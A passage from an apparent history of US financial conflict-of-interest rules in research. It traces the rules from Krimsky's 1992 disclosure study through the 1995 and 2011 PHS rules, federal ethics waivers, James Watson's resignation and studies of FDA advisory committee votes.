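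Other journals were slow to follow. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of urban and environmental policy at Tufts University, and three colleagues examined 789 articles that 14 prominent journals had published in 1992, when only the *New England Journal* and *Science* required disclosure. According to Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind*, the team looked at lead authors from Massachusetts and counted them as having a financial interest if they sat on the scientific advisory board of a company related to the work, were directors or major shareholders of such a company, or were named as inventors on a related patent or application. In 267 of the articles, or 34%, at least one lead author had such an interest. Kreeger, in *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support*, reports that virtually none of these articles mentioned it.

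Only 15% of the 1,105 authors, about 166 people, had an interest. Some of them published several articles, each of which counted towards the 34%. Massachusetts also had an unusual concentration of biomedical researchers, so the national figure may have been lower. But the team had no data on consulting or ordinary shareholdings, so an author with $100,000 of a company's shares might not have counted. Most authors who didn't disclose an interest had probably broken no rule, since 12 of the 14 journals didn't require disclosure. The study is good evidence that authors rarely volunteered the information.

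*Nature* still declined to ask for disclosure. In an editorial on Krimsky's study, its editors warned against "financial correctness". They thought it reasonable to assume that virtually every good paper relevant to biotechnology from the American coasts had an author with a financial interest, "but what of it?" They argued that the measurements were in principle unaffected and that Krimsky had not claimed any of the work was fraudulent. They were right about the limits of his study, but their assumption would have misled readers about many of the articles, since even in Massachusetts about two-thirds had no lead author with an interest of the kind he counted. A reader who assumes that every author has a stake also cannot know whether that stake is a patent that earns nothing or a tenth of a company.

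Telling only the editors does not solve this problem. Michael Macknin of the Cleveland Clinic Foundation co-wrote a study that found zinc lozenges shortened colds. Scientific American reports that he bought shares in the lozenges' maker before the study appeared and made $145,000 by selling some after the price soared. The journal's editors knew about the investment, but its readers did not.

### The 1995 rules

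The federal government proposed its replacement for the ban in June 1994 and issued the final version in July 1995. The rule applied to research funded by the Public Health Service, the group of federal health agencies that includes the NIH. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2000) contains its text.

The rule covered the principal investigator and anyone else responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research. Before the university applied for a grant, each had to tell a designated university official about any significant financial interests, including those of a spouse or dependent children, that the research would reasonably appear to affect. Outside payments counted if the researcher expected them to total more than $10,000 over the next year. Equity counted if it was worth more than $10,000 or was more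 than 5% of the company.

The official then decided whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the research. If so, the university had to manage, reduce or eliminate the conflict before it spent any of the grant. It could make the researcher sell the shares or leave the project, or it could settle for public disclosure or independent monitoring of the work. The university had to tell the funding agency that it had found a conflict and dealt with it, but it did not have to say what the conflict was.

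NIH's *Objectivity in Research* (1995) explains some of these choices. The proposal had set the thresholds at $5,000, and the agency doubled them after many commenters said this was too low. Some had pointed out that interests below $10,000 had not raised concerns at California's state universities. The agency refused to set a separate threshold for shares in unlisted companies because it would have complicated the definition. It also refused to limit the rule to clinical research, reasoning that conflicts could arise in any kind of research. The 1995 rule was therefore about as broad as the 1989 proposal, but its breadth was much less of a burden because a geneticist studying yeast, for example, only had to fill in a form.

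The agency estimated that universities would review 20,000 disclosures a year and report no more than 200 conflicts, or 1%.

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic biology and research outside medicine, adopted almost the same requirements on the same day. But it exempted organisations with 50 or fewer employees, and it required institutions to report a conflict only if they could not manage it satisfactorily.

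Reppert, in *NIH Conflict-Of-Interest Regs Impending*, had noted that a draft put nearly all responsibility for enforcement on the universities. Krimsky complained that the final version gave them no incentive to prohibit conflicts and no standards to meet, and that the result was a patchwork. This is a little unfair, because the rule set detailed standards for procedure. But it set none for the outcome, so a university could comply even if its only response to every conflict was a disclosure at the end of an article. The case for leaving the decision to universities was that they knew the research and the people. But they also wanted the grants, and some owned shares in their professors' companies. The rule did not cover a university's own holdings, which the government put off to consider separately.

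The Food and Drug Administration's 1998 rule requires researchers who test drugs and devices to report their shares, including any stake in an unlisted company, to the company that sponsors the trial. The company passes the information to the agency when it applies for approval. One clear advantage over the 1995 rule is that the officials who learn about the shares also decide whether to believe the data, and they can audit the trial or ask for another. But they learn about the shares after the trial is over, too late to protect the patients who took part.

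### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, a few days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. He had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs, and he had volunteered for a trial of the treatment's safety. James Wilson, who led the research, had founded Genovo, a biotechnology company that hoped to profit from it. Wilson and the university both owned equity in Genovo. The consent form mentioned their financial interest in a successful outcome, but not its size. Gelsinger's family sued the university, and Krimsky writes that the financial conflict was one of the grounds.

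Everyone agrees that the treatment killed him, but not on whether the money made the researchers readier to go ahead. Government inspectors concluded that the team had treated him when his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit and had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients. Eagerness to raise the value of his shares might lead a researcher to make such mistakes, but so might carelessness or a wish to be first. The family and the university settled, so no court decided the matter.

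Federal officials were careful about it too. In August 2000 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a meeting on the subject, which drew about 762 registrants and is transcribed in *Conference on Human Subject Protection and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2000). Jane Henney, who headed the Food and Drug Administration, said only that the death had raised questions about whether financial interests had clouded anyone's judgement. Ruth Kirschstein, the acting director of the NIH, thought that the pursuit of fame and the desire for important findings had historically threatened scientists' objectivity, and that money was a newer threat.

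Whatever the researchers' motives were, the case shows a weakness in the 1995 rule. The rule relied on a university to judge its researcher's shares, but here the university also held shares in the company. A university official who ordered Wilson to sell his shares, or kept him away from the trial, might have reduced the value of the university's investment.

HHS then drafted guidance suggesting that researchers disclose their financial interests to the boards that approve research on people, and possibly to the patients. The Association of American Medical Colleges and a federation of biological societies opposed it, arguing that it would over-regulate research without making patients safer. Krimsky replied that volunteering for an experiment can be one of the most important choices a person makes, and that volunteers should know anything that bears on whether to trust the investigator.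 The associations had a point about safety, since learning that a doctor owns shares doesn't protect a patient who takes part anyway.

Professional bodies adopted stricter policies. In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy said that researchers who select patients, obtain their consent or manage their care should own no equity in the trial's sponsor. The following year the Association of American Medical Colleges advised universities to presume that anyone with a significant financial interest should not conduct research on people, unless there were compelling reasons. These policies resembled the narrow ban that James Wyngaarden had expected in 1989, but neither was legally binding.

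### What the auditors found

Kirschstein told the conference that the NIH had begun visiting universities to see how its policies were working. The few visits completed by then suggested that some institutions had not developed what she called a culture of compliance. The HHS inspector general, whose office audits the department, examined the system more closely in two reports.

For *National Institutes of Health* (2008), the HHS Office of Inspector General asked the NIH's central grants office and its 24 grant-making institutes for every conflict-of-interest report they had received in fiscal years 2004 to 2006. It received 438, but the true number was unknown because the institutes and the central office kept different records. At least 89% of the reports did not state what the conflict was or how the university would manage it. Only 30 described the conflict in detail, and 15 described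 the remedy.

The universities had complied with the rule, which let them leave out these details. But without them the NIH could not tell a trivial conflict from a serious one, and its institutes rarely asked for them. The auditors recommended that the NIH require the details. The NIH accepted their findings but rejected this recommendation, arguing that collecting the details would in effect transfer responsibility for managing conflicts to the federal government. This was not a strong objection, because an agency can review information without taking over management, as bank regulators do when they examine a bank's loans.

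The second audit examined records from the universities. For *How Grantees Manage Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2009), the HHS Office of Inspector General collected disclosure forms, management plans and committee notes from all 41 institutions that had reported conflicts to the NIH in fiscal 2006. The records covered 165 researchers, of whom 111 held equity. The institutions could say how much equity only 56 of them held. Six of these held more than $100,000 in equity, and 13 owned at least half of a company.

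| What the institution did about the conflict | Researchers | Share of the 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed it | 136 | 82% |
| Reduced it | 6 | 4% |
| Eliminated it | 6 | 4% |
| Used a combination of these | 17 | 10% |

Managing a conflict often meant disclosing it in publications and talks. Some of the other measures did not seem to address the conflict at all. A few researchers, for example, certified that their primary commitment was to the university, which does not help if they own half of the company whose product they are studying. The figures show that in practice the rule seldom led researchers to sell their shares. This does not prove that the universities were lax, because independent monitoring also counts as management and may sometimes be enough.

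The audit also found that 90 percent of the institutions relied entirely on researchers to decide which of their interests were related to the research and therefore needed reporting. Nearly half did not ask for amounts, and the institutions did not routinely check what researchers told them. A researcher who sincerely believed that his shares had nothing to do with his grant would not report them, and no official would consider whether he was right. The 165 researchers were therefore only those who had disclosed an interest, at the small minority of the more than 3,000 NIH-funded institutions that had reported any conflict. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley comment on Inspector General Report on oversight of conflicts of interest*, Senator Charles Grassley, who was investigating the same subject, said he had found several doctors with federal grants who had taken money from drug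 companies without telling their institutions.

### The 2011 revision

HHS revised the rule in August 2011 and gave institutions a year to comply. In *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), it admitted that research on how conflicts affect the integrity of federally funded science was limited, but replied that the 1995 rule had been meant to prevent bias and had never depended on specific evidence of it. This is a fair defence of having a rule, but it also means nobody had a measure of bias from before 1995 to judge whether the rule worked.

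The new version dealt with much of what the auditors had criticised. Researchers now had to report every significant interest related to their professional duties, and the university decided which were related to the grant. The main threshold fell to $5,000, and any equity in an unlisted company counted. Universities had to send the NIH the details it had declined to collect in 2008. The details listed in NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest* include the names of the researcher and the company, the value of the interest, why it conflicts with the research and the main elements of the plan for managing it.

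If a university fails to identify or manage a conflict in time, it must review the research for bias within 120 days and report any it finds. This is the only part of the system that regularly requires anyone to examine the research itself, though the university is again the reviewer.

The final rule required less public disclosure than HHS had proposed. Under the proposal, universities would have had to post the conflicts of senior researchers on a website, but the final rule let them answer written requests instead. It also exempted initial grants in the small-business programme, which the proposal would have covered.

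The 2011 rule was still in force in mid-2026. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out universities' duties under grants in *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest* (as of June 2026) and the parallel rule for contracts in *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011, as of August 2026).

### One investigator under three rules

Suppose an investigator with an NIH grant owns $8,000 of shares in a listed company and 2% of an unlisted start-up. The funded research could affect both companies financially. Neither company pays him, and his family owns no shares in either.

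| | $8,000 of listed shares | 2% of the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 proposal | Prohibited, unless the university grants a waiver | Prohibited, unless the university grants a waiver |
| 1995 rule | No report needed | Report only if worth more than $10,000 |
| 2011 rule | Report | Report, whatever the value |

The 1989 proposal would have required him to report both holdings and, unless he got a waiver, sell them or put them in a blind trust. The university might well have granted a waiver for the $8,000.

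The 1995 rule exempts the listed shares, which are worth less than $10,000 and must be far less than 5% of the company. Whether it exempts his 2% of the start-up depends on the company's value. The stake is worth more than $10,000 only if the company is worth more than $500,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.02), and a new company with no product has no public price. If he judged in good faith that it was worth $400,000, he would not have had to disclose a stake that might later make him rich. At the price Schering-Plough paid for DNAX, 2% would have been worth $560,000.

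The 2011 rule closes this gap by counting any stake in an unlisted company. It also makes him report the $8,000, which is probably the less important change. In either case, he has to sell only if the university decides he should. The two later rules require different disclosures to the university, but neither specifies how it must respond.

### The follow-up audit and the limits of the rules

The HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *NIH Has Made Strides in Reviewing Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019), concluding that the NIH had improved its oversight of the conflicts that institutions reported but could do more. The report also gave the first information on the total number and types of these conflicts, 24 years after the rule began. By then there was a new concern that some investigators had failed to disclose substantial support from other organisations, including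 foreign governments, a problem that better oversight of reported conflicts does not address.

All these rules were about research or its publication, and none was designed for a scientist who advises a government on whether a technology is dangerous. The 1995 rule mentions advisory committees only to exempt researchers' pay for serving on those of public and non-profit bodies. The 2011 rule is broader, since a researcher's professional duties can include service on some panels, but the university official still has to ask whether the financial interest could affect the funded research.

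Even if the 2011 rule had applied in 1981, Paul Berg could have written his letter urging the NIH to make its recombinant DNA rules voluntary without mentioning any shares he owned in DNAX. If he had held an NIH grant, he would have had to tell Stanford about the shares, and Stanford would have considered whether they might bias his own experiments. But the rule would not have required him to disclose them when he wrote to the NIH about the safety of everyone else's. No journal's policy would have applied either, because he was not submitting an article.

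Federal regulations were stricter with members of the boards that approve research on people. Kirschstein reminded the conference that a member with a conflicting interest in a project could not take part in reviewing it, except to provide information the board requested. If David Baltimore's commercial tie had counted as such an interest, a similar rule would have let him answer the RAC's questions about his proposal for voluntary Guidelines, but not vote on it.

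## How did government treat its own scientists and advisers who held biotechnology shares?

A much older and harsher law than the grant rules covered the government's own staff and advisers. They committed a crime if they took part in a matter that affected their shares, unless an official had granted a waiver. In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought waivers almost automatically for advisers with only a few ties to industry. The NIH was less predictable. In 1990 an ethics officer cleared the biotechnology shares of James Watson, its most famous scientist, but Watson resigned two years later amid a dispute partly about those shares. In 2005 the NIH ordered most of its scientists to sell their biotechnology shares.

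### The criminal statute

Congress passed section 208 of the federal criminal code in 1962. The section, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also counts the interests of his spouse, minor children, business partner and employer, and of any organisation with which he is negotiating for a job. Until 1989 the maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

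Section 208, a criminal law, usually applies to the shares of scientists on federal advisory committees because they serve as special government employees. Section 202 of the same code defines such employees as people who work for the government temporarily, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. Krimsky and Schwab's *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017) explains that the committees themselves come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balance, independence and transparency.

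One company's application for approval is clearly a "particular matter", but a containment rule for every laboratory in the country is less like the contracts, claims and applications that the statute lists. According to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary from the Office of Government Ethics, an interest disqualifies an employee only if it has a "close causal link" to the government's action. So the law may not have stopped a shareholder on the RAC from voting on the Guidelines in 1982.

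However, agencies could read the law broadly. In September 1991 an FDA committee met to discuss whether Prozac and other antidepressants made patients suicidal. No company's application was on the agenda, but the committee could have recommended action against the drugs, so the FDA sought waivers for every member with a financial interest in any company that made antidepressants.

### The waivers

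*Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of a 1992 Institute of Medicine study of the FDA's advisory committees, describes the exceptions. An official can grant an individual two kinds of waiver, and the Office of Government Ethics can exempt whole classes of interest by regulation.

| Exception | Who can use it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver under 208(b)(1) | Any employee the law covers | The interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work |
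| Waiver under 208(b)(3), added in 1989 | Special government employees on advisory committees | The need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict |
| Exemption under 208(b)(2) | Anyone the regulation covers | The interest is too remote or too inconsequential to matter |

Suppose two advisers each own $50,000 of shares in the same company. The first has another $5 million in assets and the second has another $100,000. If the shares double in price, the first adviser becomes 1% richer and the second 33% richer. The Office of Government Ethics let agencies consider a person's other holdings when deciding whether to grant a (b)(1) waiver, so the first adviser would have the better claim to one. But the second could still get a (b)(3) waiver if the committee badly needed her expertise.

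The (b)(3) test is easiest to meet when few other people understand the subject, which is also when a biased adviser can do the most damage, because few others could correct him. Albert Gore worried about this shortage of independent experts in 1982.

A waiver lets an adviser with an acknowledged conflict take part without risking prosecution, but the conflict remains. The agency must give a copy of an individual waiver to anyone who asks, although it may withhold some details. The adviser's financial report, however, is usually confidential. If officials decide that his shares have nothing to do with the agenda, they issue no waiver, and outsiders have no easy way to check whether that decision was right.

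### How an adviser with shares joined a committee

Suppose a professor with $50,000 of shares in a biotechnology company agreed to join an FDA committee in 1992. Before appointing her, the agency's staff would have telephoned to ask about her ties to industry. They occasionally dropped candidates with too many ties, partly because they would have had to miss too many discussions. Her shares in one company would probably not have ruled her out, and nobody would have made her sell them.

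She would then have reported her investments and business arrangements on a confidential form. An official would have compared it with a list of companies the FDA regulated and drawn up her exclusions, the companies or products she could not discuss. The list was out of date, and the form's instructions did not make clear that she should include her husband's shares or her university's interests, even though section 208 covered both.

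Before each meeting she would have updated her form, and an official would have checked it against the products under review and their close competitors. If an item affected her company, she would have had to sit it out unless she received a waiver. When deciding on waivers, staff were supposed to consider how much the committee needed a member's expertise, but they often also considered whether it would have a quorum.

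The FDA commissioner could grant the waiver, but needed approval from HHS's special counsel for ethics and had to consult the Office of Government Ethics. The professor needed the waiver only to discuss her own company's product while keeping her shares, and could take part in the rest of the meeting without it.

### The FDA's waivers under scrutiny

Through the 1980s the FDA handled waivers internally, with little legal review. When the antidepressant committee met in September 1991, the staff were still using the pre-1989 law. They granted waivers to four members and two consultants under the stricter (b)(1) test, apparently unaware that (b)(3) existed. One member's university had seven current or pending research grants of about $100,000 each from companies that made antidepressants, including two pending from Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac. The National Academies Press chapter observes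 that interests like these were difficult to reconcile with the test the agency had used.

The agency was more cautious by December, when a committee on blood products considered two genetically engineered versions of a clotting factor. Genetics Institute, which Mark Ptashne had founded after Harvard declined to take shares in it, had developed one version with Baxter. The FDA excluded two members who had an interest in Genetics Institute from discussing that version, but they took part in the rest of the meeting without waivers. The other version came from a competitor, Miles Laboratories, and a setback for Miles might have helped Genetics Institute. If the two members also discussed that version, the exclusion addressed only part of their conflict of interest.

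Officials' mistakes could also hurt the advisers. One FDA consultant reviewed a treatment for the skin disease scleroderma while negotiating to join a trial of a rival treatment. The FDA was funding the trial, and he would not have been paid for it. The agency's staff decided that he had no conflict and did not seek a waiver. The company behind the treatment he had reviewed then accused him of bias, and he came under criminal investigation. A waiver would have protected him, so even an honest adviser might want officials to take a strict view of his interests.

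The Institute of Medicine's committee found no evidence that many advisers were taking part in decisions where they had significant personal financial interests. But it said that the law covered so many relationships that it affected virtually every adviser. The FDA had to consider a waiver for at least one member at almost every meeting, which could make the whole system look compromised. In December 1996, the Office of Government Ethics issued general exemptions (*61 FR 66830*), so agencies no longer had to consider every minor interest individually.

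### James Watson's shares

James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, became the first director of the NIH's genome centre in October 1989. The centre ran the agency's part of the project to map and sequence all the human genes. Watson worked there part-time while still directing Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island.

He owned shares in several biotechnology companies. Steve Usdin of BioWorld, citing an article in *Science*, reported that Jack Kress, the special counsel for ethics at HHS, had approved the holdings in 1990. By spring 1992, Kress was reviewing them again because both the holdings and the regulations had changed.

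Robert Cook-Deegan's *The Gene Wars* (1994) traces the new review to a complaint by Frederick Bourke, a businessman who wanted to start a DNA-sequencing company and was trying to recruit the leaders of a British-American project on the genome of a small worm. Watson thought this threatened one of his most successful projects and worked to keep it together. On 25 February 1992 Bourke wrote to Bernadine Healy, the director of the NIH, accusing Watson of obstructing him. Others called her office to allege that Watson had conflicts of interest.

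Bourke's letter was mostly hearsay. It implied that Watson had turned the drug company Glaxo against the venture, but Watson had talked to Glaxo about patents before he knew of Bourke's interest in the worm project. Watson was also a regular adviser to Glaxo, which might reasonably have concerned an ethics officer more than Bourke's complaint did. Healy inspected the files on Watson's finances and sent them to her superior, James Mason, whose department referred ethics questions to Kress.

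Kress again found nothing improper. He planned to recommend a waiver that would let Watson keep his shares, and officials assured Watson that it would be no broader than the waivers most senior NIH administrators had, including Healy. The (b)(3) test did not apply because Watson was being considered as the head of a centre, not as a member of an advisory committee. To grant the waiver, an official would have had to find that his interests were not substantial enough to affect his work. Healy did not want to sign. She was willing to let Mason sign instead, but he would not sign a waiver that she, as Watson's direct superior, had declined to sign.

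Department officials were soon contradicting each other in the newspapers. Kress said there was "no ethical reason" for Watson to leave, while Healy's spokeswoman said Healy "does not have the luxury of ignoring ethical questions". Healy believed the conflicts were real and Watson had to sell the shares or resign. Watson told the *Washington Post* that he could sell most of them, "but it would be pointless", because he thought Healy wanted him gone. He resigned by fax on 10 April.

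The official documents on Watson's resignation did not mention his investments. The letter from Watson (1992) gave no reason for leaving, and HHS's *Resignation of James D. Watson* (1992) thanked him. Human Genome News' *Watson Steps Down As NCHGR Director* (1992) quoted a statement in which he blamed the burden of running two institutions. That was probably part of the reason, because he had told an advisory committee in January that he would start thinking about when to leave, probably within the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Head of Federal Gene Research Agency Resigns* linked his departure to the review of his investments.

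### The quarrel over gene patents

The other explanation for Watson's departure is that he lost a fight with Healy over patents. The NIH had applied for patents on more than 2,000 gene fragments that Craig Venter, then one of its scientists, had sequenced without knowing what most of the genes did. Watson called the decision "sheer lunacy". Veggeberg reported in *Watson Departure Vexes Genome Experts* that Watson and many other genome scientists feared it would discourage international collaboration and start a race for patents. Healy said the applications were a precaution. She said that if the NIH published the fragments without applying, companies might be unable to patent the complete genes and so might not invest in drugs based on them.

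Watson and Healy already disliked each other. In 1985, when Healy was a White House science official, Watson had complained that whoever was in charge of biology there was "either a woman or unimportant". By early 1992 they were barely speaking. On 25 March they appeared together before a House subcommittee. Watson said it would be better not to patent sequences nobody understood, and Healy defended the applications. The next day Watson told friends that he had to resign.

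The quarrel seems the better explanation, because the conflict of interest could have been resolved. Kress had offered a way for Watson to keep the shares, and Watson could have sold most of them. But Healy also had reason to be careful. She had been publicly criticised for buying Genentech shares after a trial of its clot-dissolving drug had ended but before her former colleagues published the results. She later helped write strict rules on conflicts of interest in clinical trials. Signing a waiver for a famous colleague would have been awkward even if they had been friends.

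Nobody outside the government could tell whether Watson's shares influenced his opinion of the patents, because his portfolio was not public. Even a full list of his shares might not have settled the question, because his position could have helped some of his companies and hurt others. A trade association that represented many small biotechnology firms supported the NIH's application, while the drug makers' association opposed patents on sequences of unknown use.

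### The RAC's chairman and the 1992 petition

Watson's resignation gave a new argument to Jeremy Rifkin, the campaigner who had sued over the RAC's closed sessions in 1984. Pink Sheet's *NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Members' Potential Conflicts of Interest* reported that his organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, had petitioned Healy to make RAC members disclose relevant conflicts publicly. At the time, members reported their finances to the NIH office that supported the committee, which kept the information confidential.

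The petition also objected to a job change by Gerard McGarrity, the RAC's chairman. He had left the committee in January 1992 and become vice president for development at Genetic Therapy Inc., a Maryland company whose research included recombinant DNA. The committee's work had become directly relevant to such companies. Its October 1991 agenda included proposals to treat cancer patients with genetically altered cells, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1991).

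McGarrity replied in a letter to Healy on 28 May that he had made every attempt to change careers "in a totally open and honest manner" and to follow the letter and spirit of the rules. There is no evidence that he did otherwise. Section 208 did not forbid him to take the job, but once he was negotiating with the company, he could not take part in a particular matter that affected its finances unless he had a waiver. To check whether he had complied, an outsider would have needed to know when the negotiations began and what he did on the committee afterwards, but could have learned only the latter from public meetings.

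Rifkin's proposal would have helped with shares more than with job offers. Anyone could have compared a list of members' holdings with the companies on the agenda. But a member might have filled in the form before he had a job offer or was even looking for one. To learn of later offers, the RAC would have needed to ask again before each meeting, as the FDA did.

The committee discussed the petition on 2 June but took no formal position. Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, had introduced a bill to amend the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It would have required every member of a federal advisory committee to file a financial statement, but the statements would have been confidential, so the bill would not have given Rifkin what he wanted.

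### The NIH orders its staff to sell

In February 2005 the NIH announced much broader restrictions on its own scientists, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported in December 2003 that some senior NIH scientists were taking substantial consulting fees from drug companies. The new rules banned consulting for drug and biotechnology companies. Agres reported in *Alternative NIH ethics rules* that most scientists in NIH laboratories, all senior officials and everyone with authority over grants or contracts also had to sell all their shares in such companies, as did members of their families.

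The rule was much simpler to apply than section 208 because nobody had to work out whether a project might affect a company. The scientist could not own the shares either way. This made good sense for officials who awarded grants, since their decisions could affect dozens of companies. It was harder to justify for a laboratory scientist with no say over grants, whose husband might have to sell shares in a company that had nothing to do with her research. Even the failed 1989 proposal for outside researchers would have banned only shares in companies that the funded research would affect.

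On 9 March a group representing several thousand NIH scientists proposed loosening the agency's new rules on shares, consulting, and outside writing and editing, which it said would "severely and irreparably compromise" the agency's mission. Ezekiel Emanuel, the head of clinical bioethics at the NIH's hospital and one of the people behind the proposal, hoped officials would "realize that they have gone too far". As a bioethicist he was well placed to make the argument, but the rules also applied to him and his colleagues.

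The protest partly succeeded. The final rule, issued that August, kept the ban on consulting for drug and biotechnology companies but largely limited forced share sales to senior staff. Other employees could generally keep their shares unless they conflicted with their work. This was a reasonable compromise, since the people with the most power over other scientists' research faced the strictest limits.

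### The panel on genetically engineered crops

The government also takes advice from the National Academies, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863. The Federal Advisory Committee Act did not originally cover the Academies' committees. In 1997 Congress amended it so that federal agencies could use an Academies committee's advice only if no member had a relevant conflict, or if the Academies had judged the conflict unavoidable and promptly disclosed it to the public. This was stricter than the RAC's confidential reporting.

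In May 2016 the Academies published a major report on genetically engineered crops and stated in it that they had not identified any conflicts of interest among its 20 authors. Krimsky and Schwab checked this by searching journal articles, biographies, news reports and patent records from 2012 to 2016. They looked for six kinds of tie to the subject: shares, research funding, patents, consulting, employment, and seats on company advisory boards.

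Krimsky and Schwab found ties for six of the 20 members. Five had received research funding from companies and five were inventors on patents or patent applications, with four members in both groups. They found no shareholdings, but the public sources they searched would seldom reveal an ordinary investment, so this is weak evidence that the members had none.

Some of the ties were also less serious than they might seem. Universities or research foundations owned the patents listed for at least four of the five inventors, so what the inventors stood to gain would have depended on what share of the royalties, if any, they were due. One member's only tie was company funding she had acknowledged in a 2012 article. The Academies' policy covered past interests only if they could still reasonably affect a member's behaviour, so her funding may not have counted. But the other five had patents or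 industry funding while they were on the panel, and Krimsky and Schwab thought most of these ties met the Academies' definition of a conflict of interest.

Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, three leading agricultural biotechnology companies, had each given the Academies themselves up to $5 million. The crops report did not mention this money, but it did disclose that a Monsanto representative sat on the board that helped to oversee the study.

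Krimsky and Schwab had their own ties to the debate, which the journal disclosed with their article. Krimsky was an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics, and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes genetically engineered crops. These affiliations are a reason to check their judgements about which ties mattered, but anyone can look up the patents and funding statements they cited.

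The Academies had asked panel members about their investments, patents, research funding and consulting, but kept the answers confidential. Krimsky and Schwab therefore could not tell whether the six had failed to report their ties or the Academies had known about the ties and decided they did not count.

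## Does a financial stake change expert advice, and does disclosure correct it?

Krimsky and Schwab could list the crop panel's ties to industry but not tell whether the ties had changed its advice, because its 20 members published a single report. The FDA's advisory committees are easier to study because members vote individually and transcripts record each vote. Two studies that compared the votes with members' declared interests found small differences, if any, and removing the members with ties would seldom have changed the result. A larger study found that members with ties only to a drug's maker were substantially more likely to vote for the drug. Experiments have raised doubts about whether disclosure helps. In one, advisers gave worse advice when the people they advised knew about their conflict of interest.

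### How FDA advisers voted

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. Peter Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency for more disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting adviser had declared a financial interest, most often consulting work or investments. To analyze votes, the researchers used one vote from each of the 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

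Committees with more conflicted members were no more likely to back the drug. But at meetings where members disagreed, members with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 10% more likely to vote for it than those without. If 60% of the members without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would.

*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) repeated the analysis under contract to the FDA. It covered 172 meetings up to early 2008 and included committees on medical devices and vaccines. The table shows how likely members with financial ties were to vote for the product, relative to members without. A figure of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

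| Members' ties | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The result for advisers with ties to competitors is odd, because approving a drug would normally hurt those companies. The FDA concluded that its advisers tended to vote against their financial interests. Lurie's team suggested that a tie to any company might reflect a favourable attitude to industry. If so, an adviser who had given up the tie would probably have voted the same way. In the larger sample the difference was no longer statistically significant by this method, though it still appeared in a second test.

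Only 43 of the 76 meetings in Lurie's sample had any members with ties. Removing those members would not have changed any result, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Much of this difference may be due to arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed. When Ackerley's team left out unanimous votes, removing members with ties to the maker made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

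In the larger sample, removing the conflicted members would have changed 7 of 139 vote outcomes (5%). Six would have moved into or out of a tie. In the seventh, a committee voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of the flu vaccine FluMist exceeded its risks for certain young children, but without the conflicted members the vote would have gone the other way.

### One company or several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated advisers with financial ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with advisers who had no ties, the odds of voting for the maker were 1.49 times as high for advisers with ties only to the maker, and 4.97 times as high for those who sat on advisory boards only for the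 maker. For advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference from advisers with no ties that could easily have been due to chance.

If 60% of the advisers without ties voted for a drug, odds ratios of 1.49 and 4.97 would mean about 69% and 88% for advisers with ties. These differences are substantial, but the money may not fully explain them, because a company is likely to choose advisory board members who already think well of its drugs.

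An adviser who works for several competing companies may have little to gain when the FDA approves one company's drug. Ties to several companies would not have reduced the conflict of interest much for advisers on recombinant DNA, because an adviser with shares in five biotechnology companies might well have gained on all five if the NIH relaxed its Guidelines.

### What the committee votes leave out

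At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA automatically excluded any adviser who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in a company the meeting could affect. We can therefore learn little from the votes about how a founder with a large stake would behave.

Lurie's team also excluded meetings on general scientific questions from its analysis of votes, although conflicts were more common there. The team mentions one such meeting, held in 2005, on the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. One meeting cannot show how often this happens, but this one resembled the RAC's work more than an ordinary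 drug approval did, because the committee was judging the dangers of a whole class of products.

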